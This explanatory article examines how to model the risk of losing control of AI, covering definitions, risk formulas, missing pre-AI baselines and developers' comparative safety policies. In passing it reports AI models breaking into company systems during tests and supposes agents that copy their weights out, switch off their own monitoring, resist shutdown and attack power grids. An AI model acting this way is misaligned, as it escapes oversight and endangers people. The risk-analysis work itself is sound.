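# Estimating the risk of losing control of AI when there is no earlier world to compare with

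## What loss of control is and what a risk model does

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In severe cases, they also have no clear way to regain control. The idea is older than the present technology, but it has become more pressing now that companies sell general-purpose models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) as agents, which write and run code, use the internet and work for long stretches with little supervision. The second International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey guided by about 100 experts, says that some experts find human extinction a plausible outcome and others find it implausible, as The Irish Times reported in *'You should freak out'* (2026).

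Anyone who wants to say more than that loss of control is plausible needs a risk model, which is a set of scenarios that link a source of danger to a harm step by step, with estimates of likelihood and severity. Engineers have long built such models for nuclear reactors and aircraft. Building one for AI is difficult from the start, because people who write about loss of control use the term for different events.

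### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed the existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some definitions require a machine more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to control and others to oversight. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows for the possibility that people regain it.

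The broadest definition of loss of control comes from a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, a chatbot that writes three pages when asked for one would meet this definition.

The probability of loss of control can be very high or very low depending on the definition. Under the senators' wording, loss of control happens every day. If the term covers only human extinction, it has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. A figure for "the probability of loss of control" therefore means very little without a definition of the events it covers.

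The Apollo team avoided the disagreement over definitions by sorting scenarios instead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, describes a review of 130 publications that yielded 12 concrete scenarios. The team compared these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it begins). The scenarios fell into three rough bands.

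- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. Some incidents of July 2026 probably belong here, though that is not Apollo's own classification: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
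- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. An invented example is an agent that copies itself on to rented servers in several countries and goes on breaking into hospital networks until governments shut down whole data centres to get rid of it.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, and Apollo's defining case is the extinction of humanity. One of the scenarios that The Irish Times mentions, an AI acting on its own to set off a biological or nuclear disaster, would count if nobody survived.

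Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are not exact. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and plotted the result on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, so the bands are useful as vocabulary but not as measurements.

Loss of control can happen suddenly, when a system escapes its operators' control within hours or weeks, or gradually, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even if no single system escapes. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment, the usual end point of gradual loss of control, because they consider it too uncertain. Their taxonomy is therefore a better guide to sudden loss of control than to gradual loss.

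Most of the argument about probabilities concerns the bounded and strict degrees. Deviations serve mainly as evidence, because they are arguably the only degree anyone has observed so far.

### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard as a source of risk, a harm as the bad outcome that occurs, and a scenario as the chain of causes that leads from one to the other. It divides risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the steps, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management.

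In the hospital example, the hazard is a model that can copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers and has some tendency to do so. The scenario is the sequence of copying the weights, renting and paying for servers, avoiding detection, and attacking the networks. The harm is what happens to the patients.

Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model needs both scenarios and estimates, because estimates alone cannot give a full picture of the risk, and people need estimates to weigh risks against costs and benefits. They object that most public attempts at estimation stop at measuring what an AI model can do, which is an input to a risk model. If an AI model copies itself in a laboratory test, for example, nobody can tell from the result how often it would try this in ordinary use, whether its operators would notice, or how many people would be harmed.

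In its simplest form the calculation has three factors:

$$\text{risk} = f \times p \times h$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the starting event, $p$ is the probability that the starting event leads to the rest of the sequence, and $h$ is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model somewhere copies itself out once every two years ($f = 0.5$ per year), that one such escape in a thousand leads to the hospital attacks ($p = 0.001$), and that the attacks would cost $10 billion. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year. A modeller with several scenarios does this for each and adds the results, making sure to count no event twice.

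Very different dangers can have the same single figure. An accident that happens every other year and always costs $10 million also comes to $5 million a year, but hardly anyone would treat the two dangers alike. Touzet and colleagues use Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 account of risk, which describes it as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Reporting only the product of likelihood and consequence leaves out these separate parts.

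Strict loss of control also strains the formula. Extinction can happen only once, so $f \times p$ stops being a frequency in the ordinary sense and becomes a chance per year. With the invented numbers above that chance is 0.0005, and over twenty years it builds up to

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{20} \approx 0.01,$$

or about one in a hundred. The sum assumes that the yearly chance stays the same throughout, which is a poor assumption when developers replace their models every few months. As for $h$, people do not agree on a unit for the end of humanity, and a modeller may prefer to leave the harm out of the multiplication and give the probability by itself.

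A risk model can use broad categories instead of precise numbers. Touzet and colleagues point to the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which sorts threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks into broad categories of likelihood and impact. They prefer numbers where there is enough data, but stress that much of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and developers have no detailed account of how their own systems work inside.

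Stix and colleagues give a partial account of what the starting event for loss of control would be. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single catalyst to cause loss of control. The catalyst could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. In the formula, the catalyst is the starting event, and a state of vulnerability is a condition that makes $p$ large.

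They also argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, partly because no one can rule out malfunctions in advance even if researchers solve misalignment. That may well be right, but the argument gives no date or frequency, and Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so a modeller still has to find $f$ and $p$ somewhere else.

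### Comparing one risk with another

People usually estimate other dangers from past events. A base rate is how often a kind of event has occurred, per year, per person or per use, and the reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate it. The base rate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class, even when every count is accurate. If criminals have shut down the computers of two hospitals a year, the base rate for hospitals is two a year. A modeller who counts attacks on all public bodies will get a larger number, and one who counts only attacks that killed a patient will get a smaller one.

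A baseline is the situation against which a change in risk is measured. Suppose there are two attacks a year in a world without modern AI, and the rate rises to three after an AI model is released. The pre-AI baseline is two attacks a year. The absolute risk is the total, three attacks a year, and the marginal risk is the difference the model makes, one attack a year.

Uplift is a related idea: the improvement that access to an AI system gives an individual who attempts a harmful task. If a novice hacker succeeds 5% of the time alone and 15% of the time with a model's help, the uplift is ten percentage points. To calculate marginal risk from this, a modeller also needs to know how many novices try and how much damage each success does.

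These terms come from work on misuse, where human attackers existed before the AI did. For loss of control, the pre-AI baseline is zero because there was no AI system to lose control of, so subtracting it doesn't change the risk estimate.

### Who has to model this risk

Developers need risk models to decide whether to release a system, and regulators need them to check that decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how they can comply. Its recitals call for continuous assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, starting during development.

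The Code requires its signatories to always assess four risks. The Next Web, a technology news site, lists them as AI that enables biological attacks, loss of control of a model, AI that carries out cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other suitable means, and the Code adds that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code does not settle which methods meet that standard for loss of control, which is awkward because Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling for advanced AI as still in its infancy. A company could meet the wording with a careful quantitative model or, perhaps, with a few pages of scenarios, and argue in either case that nobody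 has done better.

The gap matters more now that the rules can be enforced. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the Office has little power over the terms it is enforcing. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these were their own choices.

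In the United States, by contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. A company can report an incident without having estimated its probability. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further and have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. That would require some kind of risk model, and a rather strange one, because the bill defines loss of control very broadly.

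In May 2025, the European Commission opened a public tender for technical help with assessing systemic risks, as MLex reported in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9,080,000 across six lots, including one for loss of control. The Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks contractors on the risk-specific lots to hold workshops with the AI Office and to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and matching thresholds (levels of risk that trigger further measures). It also asks them to build new evaluation tools, write a standard procedure for risk assessments and brief officials regularly on new developments.

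The notice lists "uplift studies" among the services that the risk-specific lots share. These studies fit loss of control badly because they measure what a human attacker gains from an AI system. However, the notice allows the scope to vary by lot, so the loss-of-control contractors may never have to run one.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that the research group FAR.AI leads the team for Lot 1, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI is among its partners. It is less clear who won the loss-of-control award. The Irish Times found from procurement records that the Commission had hired three organisations late in 2025: METR, a Berkeley non-profit that investigates whether AI could cause catastrophic harm; EquiStamp, a company that stress-tests models; and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks developments in the field. The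 newspaper connects their work with loss of control but does not give a lot number. Given the subject and timing, this is probably the same tender.

None of the three appears to have published a risk model from the contract so far. Under the notice, the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, which is sensible if developers might otherwise train their models to pass the evaluations. It is unclear from the notice whether outsiders will ever see the scenarios and thresholds.

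## Why a comparison with the world before AI fails

A baseline of zero is easy to subtract, but modellers also use baselines for several other purposes. They lose those uses when there is no earlier world to compare with. Misuse is the best illustration, because in that case a comparison with the world before AI does work.

### How the comparison works for misuse

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's six-step method for estimating AI risks. They intend it for all four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

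1. **Choose the scenarios.** The modeller combines types of attacker, target and method of attack. The categories for cyber attacks give 560 combinations, so the modeller keeps a few that are plausible, historically common, and likely to change if attackers use AI.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** For misuse there are four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
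3. **Estimate the baseline.** The modeller gives every factor a value for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. **Pick indicators of what AI can do.** For now these are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation turns the separate judgements into a range for the yearly damage.

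*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, carries out the third step for nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. Its figures come from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. The report assumes that no AI in this baseline world could solve even the easiest task it uses to measure uplift. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in May 2024 solved only 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. A model that solves an eighth of the puzzles is of slight use to a hacker, so the baseline is approximate, but it is probably close enough for those years.

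With invented numbers, the comparison goes like this. Without AI, 20 criminal gangs each attack hospitals five times a year, which makes 100 attacks. Two per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million:

$$100 \times 0.02 \times \$5\text{M} = \$10\text{M per year}$$

With AI there are 25 gangs making six attempts each, or 150 attacks, and 3% succeed:

$$150 \times 0.03 \times \$5\text{M} = \$22.5\text{M per year}$$

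The marginal risk is $12.5 million a year. The risk with AI is 2.25 times the baseline because there are 1.25 times as many gangs, each gang makes 1.2 times as many attempts, and each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. From this breakdown, a hospital's security team can see that the higher success rate contributes most to the increase.

Some mistakes cancel out in a comparison like this. Suppose a successful attack costs $10 million, twice the modeller's figure. Both totals double, but the ratio is still 2.25. Or suppose the modeller overlooked a type of attack that costs $3 million a year with or without AI. Both totals are then $3 million too low, but the marginal risk is still $12.5 million. A modeller can therefore be quite wrong about the overall level of cybercrime and still be right about what AI adds to it.

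People can also check a baseline. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but he could catch them because he knew roughly how often such attacks succeed. People can also check the finished model against yearly damage figures. If it predicts a tenfold rise and the figures hardly change, something in the model is wrong.

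### The same sum with a zero in it

In the third step, Murray and colleagues add in brackets that marginal risk works "somewhat differently" for loss-of-control scenarios, in which "there is no 'baseline'". They don't explain further, although the consequences are large.

Suppose that loss of control over AI systems also costs $22.5 million a year. With the pre-AI baseline at zero, the two comparisons become:

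$$\text{marginal risk} = \$22.5\text{M} - \$0 = \$22.5\text{M}$$

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\$22.5\text{M}}{\$0} \quad \text{(undefined)}$$

Subtracting the baseline risk of zero is correct, but it leaves the modeller with the absolute risk, which was the hard thing to estimate. The ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. Calling it infinite would give a risk of one dollar a year the same ratio as a risk of a billion dollars a year.

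Errors no longer cancel either. If the modeller puts the damage at half its true value, the estimate of what AI adds is also half what it should be, and there is no ratio in which the mistake cancels. If the modeller overlooks $3 million of damage, the estimate is $3 million too low. For loss of control, the modeller therefore has to get the level of risk right, which is much harder than getting a change in it right.

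A company can argue that its chatbot tells a would-be poisoner nothing that a search engine would not. If that is true, the marginal risk is small even though poisoning is dangerous. The company cannot make the same argument about an AI system that might act against its operators, because nothing posed that risk before. It can still argue that the absolute risk is small, but it needs different evidence.

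### An experiment with nobody in the control group

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same task, and let only one group use the AI model. The group without the model is the control group. If the group with the model does better, researchers can attribute the difference to the model because they assigned people at random.

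An experiment on losing control of AI has no useful control group, because people without an AI system cannot lose control of one. Researchers know this in advance, so they would learn nothing from running that half of the experiment.

A control group also shows how much of a result comes from the test itself. If the task is too easy, people without the model will do well too. Suppose an AI agent switches off its own monitoring in 3 of 100 test runs. A group of people working without AI cannot show whether the agent tends to do this or the test pushed it to. Researchers can vary the test or compare the agent with another model. These are real experiments, but they measure the difference between two settings or two AI systems, not between AI and the world before it.

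Modellers also lose a way of testing their predictions. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions about uplift studies in advance and then see whether the results match, which they expect to be perhaps their cleanest check. The plan is sensible for cyber attacks, but someone who models loss of control cannot copy it, at least not with this type of experiment.

### An attacker with no past

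A misuse model estimates how AI changes the factors that describe human attackers, but in a loss-of-control model the attacker is the AI system itself, so those factors have no historical values.

The number of actors is hard even to define, because a company may run one AI model as thousands of copies at once. If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an incident, the expected number of incidents is 0.01 a year when 10,000 copies count as 10,000 actors, but 0.000001 when they count as one. For gangs, the records used to estimate the rate also show what counts as a gang. Nobody has such records for AI systems. Treating the copies as independent may also be wrong, because they share the same weights and quite possibly the same faults.

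Intent is no easier to model. Murray and colleagues state what the attacker wants in each of their nine cyber models, and usually it is money. Touzet and colleagues say that threat modelling, the branch of risk modelling that deals with misuse, generally assumes an adversary who means to cause harm. A modeller cannot simply assume that an AI system has harmful aims of its own, because that is one of the main things people disagree about. A malfunctioning system may also do the same damage without any aim.

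Security companies have counted attempted break-ins for years, but nobody could count AI agents' attempts to evade their operators before such agents existed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* still describes loss of control as "a hypothetical state". That is a fair description of bounded and strict loss of control, but not of milder deviations, such as the Claude models' break-ins at three companies. Modellers may eventually be able to count enough of these milder deviations to estimate a rate, but it would be a rate for the world with AI, so it could not serve as a baseline.

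Existing cybersecurity tools do not solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and a review of earlier research. It points out that the standard frameworks were designed for human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and that they make no allowance for an AI system that attacks on its own initiative.

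Other risks besides AI also lack a history. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that data are often sparse or absent for risks that combine low probability with high severity, and that modellers may then have to rely on expert judgement. But experts seem to struggle most with the factors for which loss of control has no data. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated uplift for one of the SaferAI models, a ransomware attack on a small company, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The SaferAI team suggests that this may be partly because quantities have no upper limit, whereas probabilities cannot exceed one. These experts disagreed even though they had a baseline, and one gave an estimate three times lower than it, apparently without taking it into account. There is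 little reason to expect experts to agree more closely without a baseline.

### Baselines go out of date

Even for misuse, the comparison is becoming harder to make. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without advanced AI to become increasingly hard to get, because attackers are building AI into their work in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not normally record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was.

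SaferAI used figures from before the change, which works for a while. But a 2023 count of attacks gradually becomes a worse guide to what 2027 would have been like without AI, because gangs break up, companies replace their software and police forces improve. Murray and colleagues note that AI models and attack figures are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in attacks is due to AI.

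Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to recreate the baseline by recruiting people to do the work without AI. This could supply a success rate, but not the number of gangs that would have been active in a world without AI or how often they would have attacked. It is also hard to imagine a government lending its best hackers to such a study. The problem affects estimates of loss-of-control risk indirectly, because modellers who want to use figures from human attacks will also find fewer that are unaffected by AI.

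### Where people have been before

Loss of control is less exotic than the discussion so far suggests, because much of what an AI system might do after escaping its operators is what human criminals and spies already do. If an agent escapes, buys stolen passwords, uses them to enter an electricity company's network and cuts off the power, only the escape is new.

Murray and colleagues have human precedents for the rest. One of their cyber models describes one to three criminals, with about $10,000 between them, who buy passwords, copy an organisation's private data and demand money to keep it secret. Its precedent is the breach of PowerSchool, an American school-software company. In another model, a highly capable state team attacks a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers and cuts off power to tens of thousands of them for hours or days. In the largest version, the attackers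 open the circuit breakers at about 30 substations and leave around a million customers without power. Precedents for these grid attacks include Dragonfly 2.0, a hacking campaign against energy companies in 2017, and Industroyer2, malware aimed at Ukraine's grid in 2022.

These cases give a modeller something to start from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of intruders with stolen passwords get into the part of the network they need, that 5% of those manage to cause a power cut, and that the cut costs $200 million. If $f$ is the number of times per year that an AI agent escapes its operators and sets out on this course, the risk is

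$$f \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \times \$200\text{M} = f \times \$2\text{M}.$$

In a world without AI, $f$ is zero, so the total is zero. The human cases supply values for the later factors, but not a risk that the modeller can subtract from the total. Once AI exists, the total depends heavily on $f$. If an agent does this once every two years, the risk is $1 million a year, and if it does so once in a thousand years, the risk is $2,000 a year, a gap that better data on power cuts will not narrow.

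The borrowed values may also be wrong for AI systems. A success rate for human intruders reflects human limits, such as how fast people work and how many networks they can attack at once. It also reflects fear of the consequences. In both electricity models, the attackers want to do serious damage without provoking all-out retaliation. An AI system might have no such reason to hold back. If so, even the damage figure, which looks like the safest one to borrow, could be too low. But an AI system may also be less skilled than a state's best hackers, which would make the success rate too high.

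Counting outcomes regardless of their cause also restores a baseline for the whole model. Power cuts, for example, happened long before AI. If they cost a country $1 billion a year and loss of control adds $1 million, the ratio of the new total to the old one is 1.001. But one bad winter would change the total by far more than $1 million, so nobody could find the effect of AI in the yearly figures. Counting outcomes works better when the effect is large, but by then the estimate is of little use as a warning.

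### Software that got away

A more serious objection is that people lost control of software well before modern AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he intended, and it disrupted a good part of the early internet. If that counts as loss of control, the baseline risk before modern AI was not zero.

The pre-AI baseline for loss of control depends on how the term is defined. Loss of control of *an AI system* has a baseline of zero by definition. If a modeller widens the term to include any software that its operators cannot stop, the baseline becomes positive, and both the marginal risk and the ratio become usable. For example, if runaway software costs $50 million a year without AI and $80 million with it, the marginal risk is $30 million a year and the ratio is 1.6.

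But a comparison is only useful if both sides are versions of the same danger. In the hospital example, the gangs that attack with AI are largely those that would have attacked anyway, so it makes sense to subtract their earlier attacks. A self-copying program from 1988 is not an earlier version of an agent that can plan, write new code and react when people try to stop it. Subtracting the cost of the program from the cost of the agent shows how much the cost of runaway software has changed, which an insurer might want to know, but it hardly helps estimate how likely the agent is to escape.

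The objection is strongest for deviations and for milder cases of bounded loss of control, where an old-fashioned worm (a program that spreads by itself) and a runaway agent might do similar damage and need a similar clean-up. It doesn't work for strict loss of control, because no runaway program has ever done permanent harm on that scale, so the baseline is zero even under the wider definition.

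### What keeps a baseline

In the electricity scenario, values from before AI are available for some parts and missing for others.

| Part of the scenario | Is there a value from before AI? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI systems that could start it | No | It is unclear whether to count models or copies |
| How often a system attempts it | No | There are no records from before such systems existed |
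| Getting past the developer's monitoring | Partly | Employees have evaded controls at work, but monitoring designed for AI is new |
| Obtaining passwords | Yes | Figures for attacks made without AI are becoming scarce |
| Causing the power cut | Yes, roughly | There are few cases, and state teams carried out the main ones |
| Damage from the power cut | Yes | Human attackers may have held back |
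| Regaining control | Partly | Companies have removed human intruders, but an AI system might have copies elsewhere |

Most of the gaps in the data are at the start of a scenario, and the data are generally better towards the end. If a scenario ends in something people have never done, such as killing everyone, data for the later stages are missing too.

Murray and colleagues believe that their method will still work for loss of control, though they say it needs more testing. They argue that, like the other risks, loss of control has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They are probably right about the steps. Their way of choosing scenarios is less suitable, because it favours historically common attacks. They acknowledge this bias but argue that new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking a new kind of target, will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the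 next 12 months. That may be reasonable for cybercrime, but the risk of losing control comes entirely from new combinations.

The later steps of the method would change too. A modeller can still divide a scenario into factors and run the simulation at the end, but for the factors at the start, experts have to estimate the figure itself because there is no known figure for AI to raise. The indicators would also have to measure how often an AI model tries to break into a network unasked, which a hacking benchmark does not do.

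## Using other AI models as the baseline

A developer with no pre-AI world to compare with can still compare a new AI model with an existing one, either its own previous model or a competitor's. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), call this a post-AI baseline, because it includes the most dangerous models already available. A pre-AI baseline might assume only the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. As a result, "no significant increase in risk" could mean no significant increase over a search engine or over a recent chatbot.

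Comparing a new model with an older one is attractive for loss of control because the baseline is no longer zero. Suppose an agent built on the old model switches off its own monitoring in 60 of 1,000 test runs, and an agent built on the new model does so in 30. The new rate is half the old one, so a developer can say that the new model is less prone to do this.

### The case for comparing models

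Some mistakes again cancel out in the ratio. If the test provokes this behaviour three times as often as ordinary work does for both models, the true rates are 2% and 1%, but the ratio is still one half. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticise one kind of comparison in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but they accept that a comparison can be meaningful when absolute risk is hard to quantify.

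The other argument is that one company may not be able to reduce the risk by acting alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. On this view, a developer should consider how much its decision changes the total risk from everyone's AI, which will sometimes be very little.

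The argument for using other models as the baseline is easiest to accept for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a new one only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other models, it adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes the most intensive testing and outside audits for a release that exceeds the best closed models, and lighter checks for one well below them. It also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare new models with existing ones.

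A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argued in a 2025 report that a developer holding to a 2023 standard could fall behind less careful competitors. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a standard set in 2023 would not reflect those changes.

### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how developers will handle catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The other rows below describe the frameworks as of October 2025, though OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

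| Developer | Version | Comparison | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | May justify going ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway | Must disclose more, and needs approval from its board and an oversight trust if this argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Must confirm the facts, announce the change, not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
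| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Regards its recommendations as effective only if the whole field applies them |
| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a model as a critical risk only if a threat scenario would not occur without it | Has not made clear how it applies this test |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | Makes the comparison as part of a wider assessment |
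| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | Does not specify whether other AI models count as tools |

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The only exception that mentioned competitors was for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic would have consulted governments first. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped the commitment to bring the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do.

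Anthropic has kept some duties that do not depend on a comparison. It still promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if its share of the total is small. Competitors can also make its obligations stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research, or if all its rivals with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will delay development as long as it needs to meet the standard. It makes no such promise for when a rival's safety measures are weak, which is when a promise would be hardest to keep. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

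To use a clause like OpenAI's, a developer has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how well its safeguards work, and whether relaxing the developer's own safeguards would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can find this out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. Judging a competitor's model is presumably harder, since companies may exaggerate performance in public and keep their safeguards secret.

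Other industries normally compare a new system with existing ones, but not with the worst competitor. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as good as the old one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival has killed more people. They also find it unclear whether the EU's code of practice allows AI developers to relax safety measures on these grounds. The code does seem to allow comparison with open models for security measures, such as protection against model theft.

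### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

The monitoring example assumes that a researcher can see when an agent has misbehaved. Often nobody can tell which of two systems made the better decision. The correct answer may be unknowable, arrive years later or cost too much to establish, or an organisation may not have collected it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes measuring differences between the two systems' outputs instead of scoring either system against the correct answer.

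Evaluators using MARIA can choose among three kinds of comparison. To compare predictability, they give each system the same input many times, or reword it, and measure how much the output varies. To compare capability, they use benchmarks and practical measures such as speed or agreement with human reviewers. To compare "interaction dominance", they have the systems play each other at games that a computer can score, such as a debate in which a system wins by changing its opponent's position. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators call the systems incomparable.

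Chen and colleagues tried part of the method at an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ too much. The organisation wanted to replace one reviewer with a language model. The model's scores were stable when it marked each application ten times, but their level differed systematically from that of the humans' scores. The model also agreed with the humans less than they agreed with each other, and there were signs of a mild shift in favour of large vendors. These findings are useful, and obtaining them did not require establishing which applications deserved to win.

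Chen and colleagues' method depends on the assumptions that the risk of the existing human process is tolerable and that the AI brings no qualitatively new risks that overwhelm the safeguards. These assumptions are reasonable for paperwork, but both are disputed for loss of control. The measures can also mislead. An agent that always switches off its monitoring is perfectly predictable, and winning a persuasion game is good for a reviewer but worrying in an agent that might want to talk its operators out of shutting it down.

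Using an earlier AI model as the baseline can also hide risk, because developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. Chen and colleagues warn that measures of agreement may be invalid if one system learned from the other's data. If both models have the same hidden fault, they will agree, and the comparison will show no added risk.

### Small increases add up

Suppose a developer allows each new model to be at most 20% riskier than the last, which sounds modest. If every release uses the full allowance, then after ten releases the risk has risen by a factor of

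$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2.$$

The total risk can grow even though the developer has kept to its rule every time. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It is also Alaga and Chen's main worry about post-AI baselines, and they recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Making each increase in risk smaller doesn't limit the total if there are more releases. Twenty releases that each add 9.5% lead to almost the same total as fewer, larger increases, since 1.095²⁰ is about 6.1. A yearly limit would at least stop a developer from avoiding the limit by releasing more often. But if several developers each have their own limit, the total risk can still rise faster than any one limit would suggest.

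Using competitors' models as the baseline also allows sudden jumps in accepted risk. If one careless company releases a model five times as risky as the rest, every developer that uses the riskiest available model as its baseline can accept that much risk in one step. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor limits this only a little, because being slightly safer than a very unsafe model is enough to meet it.

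A fixed baseline prevents the drift. If the developer compares every release with the original model and allows a total rise of 50%, the second release is within the limit at 1.44 times the original risk, but the third exceeds it at 1.73 times. The developer then has to improve its safeguards or stop. New safeguards can bring a ratio below one, so a sixfold rise is a possible result of the rule, not a forecast.

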